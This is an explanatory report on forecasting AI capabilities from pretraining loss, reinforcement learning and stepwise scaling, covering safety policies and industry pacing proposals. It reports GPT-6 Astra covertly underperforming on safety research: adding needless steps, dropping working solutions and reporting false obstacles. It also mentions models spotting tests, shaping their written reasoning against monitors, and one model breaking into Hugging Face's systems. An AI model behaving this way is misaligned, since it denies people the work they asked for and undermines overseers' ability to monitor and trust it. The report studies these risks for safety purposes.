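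### Abilities that nobody has named

All these methods need a named ability and a test for it. Repeated attempts require answers that someone can check, sorting requires a set of questions, fine-tuning requires examples of the task, and Howe's rule requires a measure of the behaviour and an account of the mechanism behind it. A developer can therefore use these methods to monitor known concerns, but an ability that nobody has listed will go unmonitored, even if traces of it appear early.

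Some researchers are trying to find skills without listing them first. Michaud and colleagues automatically grouped tokens by how training on each one would adjust a model's parameters, and many of the groups corresponded to a recognisable skill. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) divided the training loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden. These techniques could help a developer notice an unexpected ability soon after a model acquires it, but they cannot forecast one because they detect a skill only once the model has begun to use it.

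## Allowing for what later training adds

Most of the forecasts above concern a model that has just finished pretraining. Its developer will then train it further, let it reason at length before answering and connect it to tools, all of which can make it far more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers track and compare their models by pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, publicly disagreed in December, giving examples of models that had nearly equal losses but very different abilities.

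### How a model can improve without predicting text better

When a developer measures loss, the model only predicts text that somebody else wrote. It doesn't produce an answer of its own or work anything out first.

Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning (RL) might raise that to 80%. The model may have learned few new facts, and it may not have become better at predicting other people's writing. Even if it had, the published loss would stay the same, because developers measure it before RL.

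Small gains in reliability compound over a long task, just as they do over a long answer. If a task takes 200 steps and every step must be right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 13% of such tasks, and one that does so 99.8% of the time will finish 67%. Yet this improvement would lower the loss by only about 0.008 on a token that decided a step, and by much less on average over ordinary text. A model that reasons at length can also go back and correct a step, which has the same effect as making fewer mistakes.

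Tools can also extend what a model can do, without any further training. A model that writes a correct program 20% of the time has an 89% chance of writing at least one correct program in ten independent attempts. If it can run good tests on the programs, it can pick out one that works.

Forecasters can allow for some of this by making more than one prediction. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, from February 2025, gave separate low and high forecasts for agents on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The researchers used a model's release date to predict its rating in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between chatbots' answers, and then used that rating to predict its test score. The low forecast assumed a basic agent with no extra computation at the time of use. The high forecast assumed that someone had improved the agent's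 prompts, tools and surrounding software. This is a sensible way to handle elicitation, but forecasters can calibrate the high estimate only on techniques that people have already found.

### What OpenAI's loss figures show

Pachocki says the measure OpenAI now relies on most to judge pretraining progress is loss on its internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of that code, held out from training.

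The losses quoted in the first section are easier to interpret as probabilities. If they use natural logarithms, e^(−loss) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right tokens:

| Model | Loss | Average probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
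| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The geometric mean is lower than an ordinary average when the probabilities vary. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and the next 18%, the geometric mean is about 40% and the ordinary average is 54%.

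Between GPT-4 and the model that produced the mathematics, the average probability per token rose from 40% to 47%, a factor of about 1.16. This small per-token gain compounds to a factor of e^15 over a passage of 100 tokens, so the later model would typically give the whole passage a probability about 3.3 million times as high as GPT-4 would.

This arithmetic gives no indication of mathematical ability, however, and Pachocki acknowledges that it was unclear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Someone who knew in 2023 that a future OpenAI model would reach a loss of 0.76 could not have used that to predict anything about open problems. OpenAI learned what belonged in the last column of the table by using the finished models, so the entry for future models names no particular ability.

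It is also unclear how much the lower loss contributed to the models' mathematical ability. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but points out that everything about the models was improving over the same period, so a correlation between loss and mathematical ability doesn't show that one caused the other. The loss describes the model before RL, so it can't show how much later training contributed.

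Pachocki nevertheless thinks, based on the episode, that a similarly sudden run of discoveries could occur in research on pretraining itself, perhaps as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that this field relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but notes that researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. This is a reasonable argument by analogy, but it doesn't come from the loss curve, which gives no reason to expect the breakthrough at one loss value rather than another.

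Equal falls in loss may also differ in importance. Pachocki says nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test text. If the minimum were 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed almost half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same fall would have removed about a quarter. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach the minimum, and each small improvement to bring a larger gain in ability. A forecaster who extended the curve as a straight line could therefore be wrong about both the loss and the ability it implies.

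### Comparing losses between models and companies

Loss figures can be hard to compare even between models from the same company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published curve may not correct for the change.

Suppose, for example, that a file contains 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. A new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 longer tokens. A model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 900, but its average loss per token is now 1.00, so it would look worse. If OpenAI's new tokenizer produced fewer tokens, an uncorrected curve would understate the company's progress.

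Dividing the total loss by the file's length in bytes avoids this problem. If the file in the example has 4,000 bytes, both models score about 0.32 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies with different tokenizers may need to report their results this way.

Microsoft did not need the conversion for its own model, MAI-2 Base, because it tested the model on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a loss of 0.819, equivalent to an average probability of 44%. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the figures are directly comparable, and Suleyman put the model roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Few companies could repeat this test, since it required access to a rival's private code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Suleyman does not generally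 consider different laboratories' scores directly comparable.

Two models with equal loss can also differ in ability if they were trained on different data, as experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed. Pachocki writes, for example, that the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 on code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they were trained on. The choice of test text matters for newer models too, because a model trained mostly on software would do well on OpenAI's measure even if it were mediocre at everything else.

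The shape of the curve is also open to doubt. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. The small sample matters more for differences of a few thousandths than for the fall from 0.91 to 0.76. PYMNTS also cites researchers at Google DeepMind who say that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. This is because loss measures how well a model predicts text, including any common mistakes in it.

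### Models with nearly equal loss and different abilities

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and says that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection is to relying on it for the finished system. He compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, report the same figures:

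| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's score rose by 22 points, while the average probability of the right token went from 40.5% to 40.6%. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain in score to reinforcement learning. The three Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Anthropic uses its own data and units for loss, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

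Conversely, GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3, so a forecaster who ranked the models by loss would have put them in the wrong order.

A straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gives a rough estimate of the error. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. The line predicts a score of about 128 for o3, which is 21 points below its actual score of 149. A model on that line would need a loss of about 0.84 to score 149. Two points are too few for a reliable line, and both models had some post-training of their own, but RL and long reasoning evidently added more in this case than the whole improvement in pretraining from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

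The scores are fairly close to those from an outside measure. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, gives o1 142.7, almost identical to Kaplan's score, and o3 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Kaplan's 149 for o3 is just above that range. The gain from o1 to o3 is therefore 6.5 points on Anthropic's version of the index and 4.4 on the public one, though the loss hardly changed between the two models.

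These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RL. The reasoning models also do more computation when they answer, and the companies may have changed other things between releases. Separating these causes may not matter much to a forecaster, since a prediction based on loss would miss the gains from all of them.

Faisal quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A developer who expects a much lower pretraining loss should therefore prepare for at least the abilities that usually come with it, but cannot assume that a system is no more capable just because its loss is unchanged. The lower bound is only a tendency, because poor post-training can leave a good pretrained model hard to use.

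Kaplan's post also weakens the case for forecasting from estimates of training compute, as outsiders often do because they rarely know a new model's loss. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer. According to Faisal, outside estimates had been much higher, and better training methods had contributed more than observers assumed. Someone who had put the correct compute figure into an old scaling law would have underestimated these models.

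### What happens when loss becomes a target

A measure that is useful for research can become unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and Kaplan applies it to Pachocki's suggestion that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. A company could keep its reported loss high by leaving some code out of pretraining and teaching the model to program afterwards. The loss on a test made of code would then understate what the finished system could do. Past correlations between loss and ability come from companies that were trying to make loss as low as possible, so those correlations may not hold for a company trying to keep it above some value.

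Kaplan also expects that pressure applied only to pretraining would lead companies to use more RL. Faisal says the likely result would be smaller pretrained models with heavier post-training. Lorica adds that companies could use the time to find better training methods. In either case, forecasts based on loss would become less accurate just as more people came to depend on them.

More RL could bring its own problems. If a training task is scored badly, a model can learn to pursue the score in ways its developer did not intend. Kaplan also cites automated ratings of misaligned behaviour in recent Claude models (lower is better), which fall as the pretrained models get larger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. These ratings suggest that more pretraining need not make behaviour worse. But he also warns, according to IT之家, that models have become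 better at recognising when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests would also get a lower rating, and four models are too few to tell whether the larger ones behave better in general or only when tested.

Pachocki and Kaplan agree on more than the headlines about their exchange suggest. Both think that loss is informative about a pretrained model and that companies should publish it. Pachocki himself says that loss leaves out step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. He proposed combining it with other measurements, and Kaplan wants to add tests of the finished model, including whether it can evade monitoring. Both also expect better pretraining to make models harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down, and says that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than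 earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked.

They disagree mainly about where surprises come from. Pachocki regards pretraining as the main source of new abilities, which later training then brings out. On this view, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 mattered because the model could already use step-by-step reasoning productively, and OpenAI later developed that ability into its reasoning models. Kaplan's figures show how large the second stage, later training, can be. The two positions are compatible if pretraining determines which abilities RL can build on.

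RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each training problem. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has only a 6% chance of solving a given problem at least once. If it succeeds once in ten, the chance is 99.9%. A modest improvement in pretraining could therefore make a task trainable, and the resulting jump in ability would appear during RL. A forecaster could look for this in advance by measuring success rates over many attempts, as Hu and colleagues did.

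### Extrapolating the gains from reinforcement learning

If loss leaves out what RL adds, the obvious remedy is to forecast that part separately. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the study that introduced a training recipe called ScaleRL. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one specialised chip, and described the progress of each run with an S-shaped curve:

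R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out from training, and C is the compute spent on RL. R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the success rate rises. Pretraining loss usually follows a power law, but a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a curve with a ceiling suits it better.

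The ceiling and the speed of learning are separate, and a forecaster who looks only at early results can confuse them. Take two invented recipes that both start at 20%, with B equal to 1. Recipe X has a ceiling of 60% and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 70% and needs 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway:

| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 30% |
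| 4,000 | 52% | 45% |
| 16,000 | 58% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 68% |

A developer who compared the recipes at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose X, the worse recipe for a longer run. Khatri and colleagues found real cases where a method that looked better with little compute did worse with more. Many of the details they varied mainly changed how fast the model learned, but others changed the ceiling. Letting the model write longer chains of reasoning slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%.

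For a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the run followed the prediction closely. They also successfully forecast a larger model's run from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. So a developer can tell fairly early whether a stable RL run is worth continuing.

These extrapolations were short, however, covering factors of two and about three, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. They also extended a run that had already started, on the same model, with problems like those it was training on. A curve fitted to one model's results on mathematics problems does not give the ceiling for its successor or predict the model's ability in biology. A curve fitted before the change in numerical precision would have predicted a ceiling nine points too low, however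 accurate the fit.

A forecaster is closer to needing a trend that extends from smaller models to larger ones. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics. Larger models learned more from the same amount of compute or data, and errors fell according to a power law as training continued. The advantage of size seemed to level off in the largest models. This suggests that RL gains can follow a regular trend across model sizes as well as within a training run, at least for one family of models and one subject where a program can check the answers.

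No one could have predicted from either kind of curve when companies would start using RL on a large scale. Progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed once reasoning models arrived in 2024. In late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* broke this down by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic started using large-scale RL for reasoning later, while others credit its later acceleration to AI tools that help with the company's research. The data are too sparse to settle the matter, but the two explanations lead to different forecasts. A new training method would increase the speed of progress once, whereas AI help with research could keep increasing it.

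### A behaviour that the previous model did not show

Later training can also change a model's behavior in ways that make it less useful. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling the user. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, its researchers noticed that on safety tasks Astra was adding unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself.

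OpenAI then built a test to measure the effect. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, published by IT之家, reports that the researchers prepared pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. They changed only the comments, the documentation, and the names of variables and functions, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. They graded the work against a checklist hidden from the model. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did essentially as well on one version as on the other.

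Open refusals explain only a little of the gap. When the researchers excluded the cases Astra refused, a gap of 5 percentage points remained. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they also excluded every case where the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but it has not established the cause.

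The gap was close to zero at the start of RL and grew to 6 points during it. In certain tests, one of the automatic graders used in RL tended to favour covert underperformance over open refusal or full completion, though OpenAI could not show that this grader was responsible. A forecaster who had run the same test on GPT-5.6 Sol would have found no gap to extrapolate. Running the test on copies of Astra saved during RL would have revealed the change before training ended, but OpenAI created the test only after its staff noticed the problem in their own work.

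## Choosing between small steps and one large leap

OpenAI could only tell that Astra's behaviour was new because it had an earlier model to run the same test on. A developer who can't forecast everything a new system will do can still choose how large a step to take and what to check before the next one.

### The arithmetic of a thousandfold increase

Suppose a developer wants a model with 1,000 times the training compute of its current one, but trusts its forecasts only up to a fourfold increase, about the furthest Snell and colleagues could predict by fine-tuning weaker models. The developer would need five rounds, since 4^5 = 1,024. In each round, it would forecast what the next model can do, train it, test it, and use the results to make the next forecast. If its forecasts were reliable only up to a 1.9-fold increase, as in Snell and colleagues' worst test, it would need eleven rounds.

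The intermediate models are fairly cheap. If the present model used 1 unit of compute, the next five use 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 units. The first four together add 340 units, or 33% of the cost of the last. In general, if each model uses f times the compute of the one before, the intermediate models add about 1/(f − 1) of the final model's cost. The table also assumes six weeks of testing per round:

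| Increase per round | Rounds | Extra compute | Total testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 100% | 60 weeks |
| 4 times | 5 | 33% | 30 weeks |
| 10 times | 3 | 11% | 18 weeks |
| 32 times | 2 | 3% | 12 weeks |
| 1,000 times | 1 | none | 6 weeks |

The larger drawback of small steps is probably the time they take. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Going from one round to five adds 24 weeks of testing, so a company could lose its lead unless it tests one model while preparing the next.

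In return, the developer replaces most of the extrapolation with measurement. Suppose a forecaster believes that each fourfold increase lowers the loss by 0.030, when it really lowers it by 0.036. After a single leap of five fourfold increases, the forecast is off by 0.030. If the developer takes them in five rounds, the forecast is never off by more than 0.006, because each one starts from a measured loss and the forecaster can correct the slope after the first round. On the invented test in the section on extrapolation, an error of 0.006 at the steepest part of the curve shifts the predicted score by about 6 percentage points, and an error of 0.030 shifts it by about 24.

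### What small steps can and can't prevent

Small steps also let a developer find mistakes before using much compute. If a fault in the training data shows up in the 4-unit model, the developer has wasted less than half a percent of the compute that the 1,024-unit model would have used. Releasing the intermediate models also gives other people time to adapt. Before a stronger model is released, companies can fix the security holes that a weaker one finds.

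If an ability appears at some threshold of compute, small steps limit how far past it the new model goes, though they don't keep the developer from crossing it. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the thousandfold range, measured on a logarithmic scale. A single leap would typically end at 32 times the threshold compute, and the fourfold step that crosses the threshold would typically end at twice that compute. With small steps, the developer therefore first sees the ability in a model that has only just acquired it, when it is easier to study and contain.

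A small step can still produce a large change in what a system can do. For example, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss. Luck in training can also decide whether an ability appears, as Zhao and colleagues found in small models. A developer should therefore limit the size of each step on several measures at once, including the amount of RL.

Repeated tests help only if they cover the right ability. If a set of tests has a 20% chance of missing a problem each time, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it five times in a row is about 0.03%. But if nobody has thought to test for that problem, the tests will miss it in every round. More rounds also give people more opportunities to notice something unexpected in ordinary use, which is how OpenAI's staff found Astra's underperformance, but that is much less reliable than a test.

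Steps that are acceptable one at a time can also add up to an unacceptable change. For example, a company might approve a new model if its success rate on a dangerous task is at most 1.5 times its predecessor's. If the rate starts at 0.1% and rises by the maximum each time, it will reach 5.8% after ten models, even though each one passed. The remedy is to set some absolute limits, so that the tenth model is held to the same limit as the first.

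### The case for fewer and larger steps

Good testing takes skilled people, and a company has a limited number of them. Ten rushed rounds of testing may reveal less than three careful ones, particularly if testers need weeks to find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability. Small steps also make it easier to put off a decision than a large jump does, since no single increase looks important enough to stop for.

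A developer can also test a single large run in steps. A run that ends at 1,024 units of compute passes 4, 16, 64 and 256 units on the way, and the developer can save and test a copy of the model at each point. The copy at 256 units is one fourfold step from the end, so in principle the developer gets the same warning as from a series of separate models, without having to train them.

However, the saved copies are imperfect substitutes for finished models. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the loss, so a copy from the middle of a run looks weaker than a finished model would. A developer can partly correct for this by quickly finishing the copy's training in a separate run and testing the result.

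Post-training is harder to anticipate because it happens only at the end. Astra's underperformance developed during RL, so tests on copies saved during pretraining would have missed it. The developer would have to put some of those copies through post-training too, which reduces the savings. By that stage the company has also bought the chips and planned around the finished model, so it may find stopping harder than not starting.

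### Continuous progress or a "sharp left turn"

How much warning small steps give depends partly on how AI progresses overall. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that progress will probably be continuous. He reasoned that before anyone builds a system powerful enough to transform the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. Because that system would still be extremely valuable and many people would be trying to build it, it would have changed the world a good deal before the better one arrived.

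Christiano made his claim testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. "Continuous" progress can therefore be fast, and Christiano's view implies large effects sooner than the alternative does.

Human evolution is the usual counterexample to the claim that abilities improve gradually. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build one, so easy gains remained when that ability began to matter. AI companies have been trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such gains early. This is a good answer for abilities that companies want to sell, but a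 weaker one for abilities that nobody is trying to produce, such as evading a monitor.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a more abrupt possibility in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that a system will at some point reason well enough to master many fields it was not trained in, much as humans reached the Moon without having evolved to build rockets. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He argues that good behaviour will not generalise along with ability. The world corrects false beliefs, since a rocket built on bad physics fails, but nothing corrects a wrong goal in the same way. Training that kept a weaker system well behaved may therefore stop working just when the system becomes much more capable. Soares compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured reproduction but humans became clever enough to understand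 it and invent contraception.

Small steps are much more useful if Christiano is right. Developers would see mild versions of serious problems in weaker models, and their solutions would have a fair chance of working in stronger ones. If Soares is right, a model that passes every test before the turn gives little information about models after it. Smaller steps would still limit how far the next model went past the turn, but only if its developers noticed the turn in time.

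Christiano's view would gain support if AI's economic effects grew well before it could replace most workers, and if safety methods kept working as models entered new fields. Soares's view would gain support if a model suddenly did well in many fields outside its training while safeguards that worked on its predecessor failed. A sudden gain in one field would not be enough to support Soares's view. According to Pachocki's post for OpenAI, the company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after it had been posing open problems to them for more than a year. That progress was abrupt, but it was in an ability the company was already testing.

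An outside measurement fits Christiano's picture somewhat better. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic. METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Most of the gain comes from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

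Smooth progress is only weak evidence against Soares, though, because he also expects it until the turn. If, on his view, each step has a 10% chance of bringing the turn, there is a 59% chance that five steps will pass without it. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely, and who took Christiano's to guarantee smooth steps, would still give Soares's a 37% probability after those five steps.

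### Growing a network that is already trained

A developer can also take small steps by enlarging a trained network. In stacking, researchers train a shallow network, copy its layers to make a deeper one and continue training. The deeper network is still a monolithic system, but it starts with much of what the shallow one learned instead of with random parameters.

In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Wenyu Du and colleagues (2024) found that stacking reduced the computation needed for training. Their model with 7 billion parameters needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that an ordinarily trained model reached after 300 billion, about 35% fewer. They tested no larger models, and 7 billion parameters is small by current standards.

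In *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) deepened models in stages by copying their middle layers, a form of stacking that sped up training by up to 40%. The stacked models' loss was similar to that of ordinary models or slightly worse, but they did better on reading comprehension and mathematics. Stacking may therefore be an exception to Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that a model's design hardly affects the relationship between loss and ability. A forecaster who fitted a curve to ordinary models and applied it to a stacked one would probably underestimate its ability.

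Researchers adopted stacking to save computation, not to make models safer. Each enlargement is a convenient point for testing, but the network is still an unfinished pretrained model, with the same disadvantages as any other copy saved during training.

### Making releases rise evenly

Many developers already release models in small steps. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and argues that it lets society adapt as the technology improves. Outside observers think the company has kept the steps similar in size by alternating new pretrained models with additional reinforcement learning. They infer this from prices, knowledge cutoff dates, and tests of whether the models can answer questions about recent deaths.

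According to this reading, GPT-5.2 was a new pretrained model with just enough RL to overtake GPT-5.1, which had an older base and a lot of RL. GPT-5.4 then applied much more RL to the GPT-5.2 base, which brought it close to GPT-5.5, the first release built on a larger base. Users saw steady improvement, although the underlying models advanced in jumps.

The details are uncertain, and some observers doubt that GPT-5.2 had a new base at all. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's loss figures as showing that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If that is right, GPT-5.3 probably did not reuse its predecessor's base.

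If this reading is roughly right, small steps between releases can hide a large step inside the company. The first release on a new base model could improve a lot through RL alone, so tests of it would understate what the same base model could do a few months later. The developer would need to forecast what the fully trained version could do before releasing the first one.

### From a limited test to a billion requests

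Releasing a model is itself a step, even when the model doesn't change. A developer may test a model on thousands of requests before the public sends it billions, so behaviour too rare to appear in the tests may appear in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from the smaller number of requests to the larger one.

They estimated, for each test request, the probability that the model would respond with a particular harmful behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Most of these probabilities were far too small to produce a failure in ordinary testing. But the largest probability in the sample grew regularly as the number of requests increased. If p is that largest probability and n is the number of requests, then approximately

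−ln p = c × n^−α,

where c and α are positive constants that the researchers fit to the riskiest requests in the sample.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 10^9 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^6 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 9 to 6, and the formula predicts that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, to 4, then 2.7, then 1.8. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have a 0.01% chance, the worst of 100,000 about 0.2%, and the worst of a million about 1.7%. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 ordinary tests could therefore still expect failures after release.

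Jones and colleagues made useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. They assumed that the public's requests would resemble the test requests. This is a serious limitation because people who want harmful output will search for requests that work and share the ones they find.

OpenAI now widens access to its models in stages, so it can check such forecasts along the way. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which models run in isolated environments; internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned. It also conducts frontier training without live internet access. Alignment and controls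 on the surrounding system become more important as access widens.

These stages limit how many people and systems a model can affect at once, but a developer could follow all of them and still, in one leap, train a model much more capable than its predecessor.

### Test intervals in safety policies

Some companies have written limits on step size into their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the features that the policies share, alongside conditions for halting development and efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities. Early policies set intervals in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as though they were extra compute:

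| Policy | Test after each increase of | Rounds in a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 10 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times, and every three months | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 (an aim) | 6 times, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | 4 |

The time limits were meant to catch improvements from post-training and better tools, which can accumulate without a new pretraining run. In 2024, Anthropic extended its interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. That gives testers more time to do each round properly but also lets twice as much post-training build up between rounds.

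The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped the twofold rule and relied on capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. This distinction is sensible because a sufficiently dangerous model can do harm from inside the laboratory. But it works only if the company notices during training that a model is approaching the "Critical" threshold.

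That became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI judged that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused some RL training for two weeks, kept its largest planned RL run on hold and began rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023.

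OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's obligations under EU law, uses specific compute thresholds, unlike the *Preparedness Framework*. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and must revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities. The second rule is more useful to forecasters because RL can change those capabilities a great deal within six months.

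### Proposals for advancing in agreed steps

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed that the whole industry advance in controlled steps. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI worries that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control.

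OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity and other evaluations. To pass the first limit, developers would mainly have to satisfy criteria for monitorability, meaning how reliably people or other programs can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In an earlier post, Pachocki suggested that a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's written chain of reasoning could be a milestone. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models, and to challenge each other's safety arguments before anyone first uses a model beyond the limit.

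Anthropic's proposal focuses on how companies use one model to build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes stopping AI development but argues for slowing it enough to proceed safely. He wants US law to require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with access similar to that of employees, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace frontier development. To limit self-improvement, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

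Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, but may use it for safety, alignment and security work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the hold to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security was not good enough by then.

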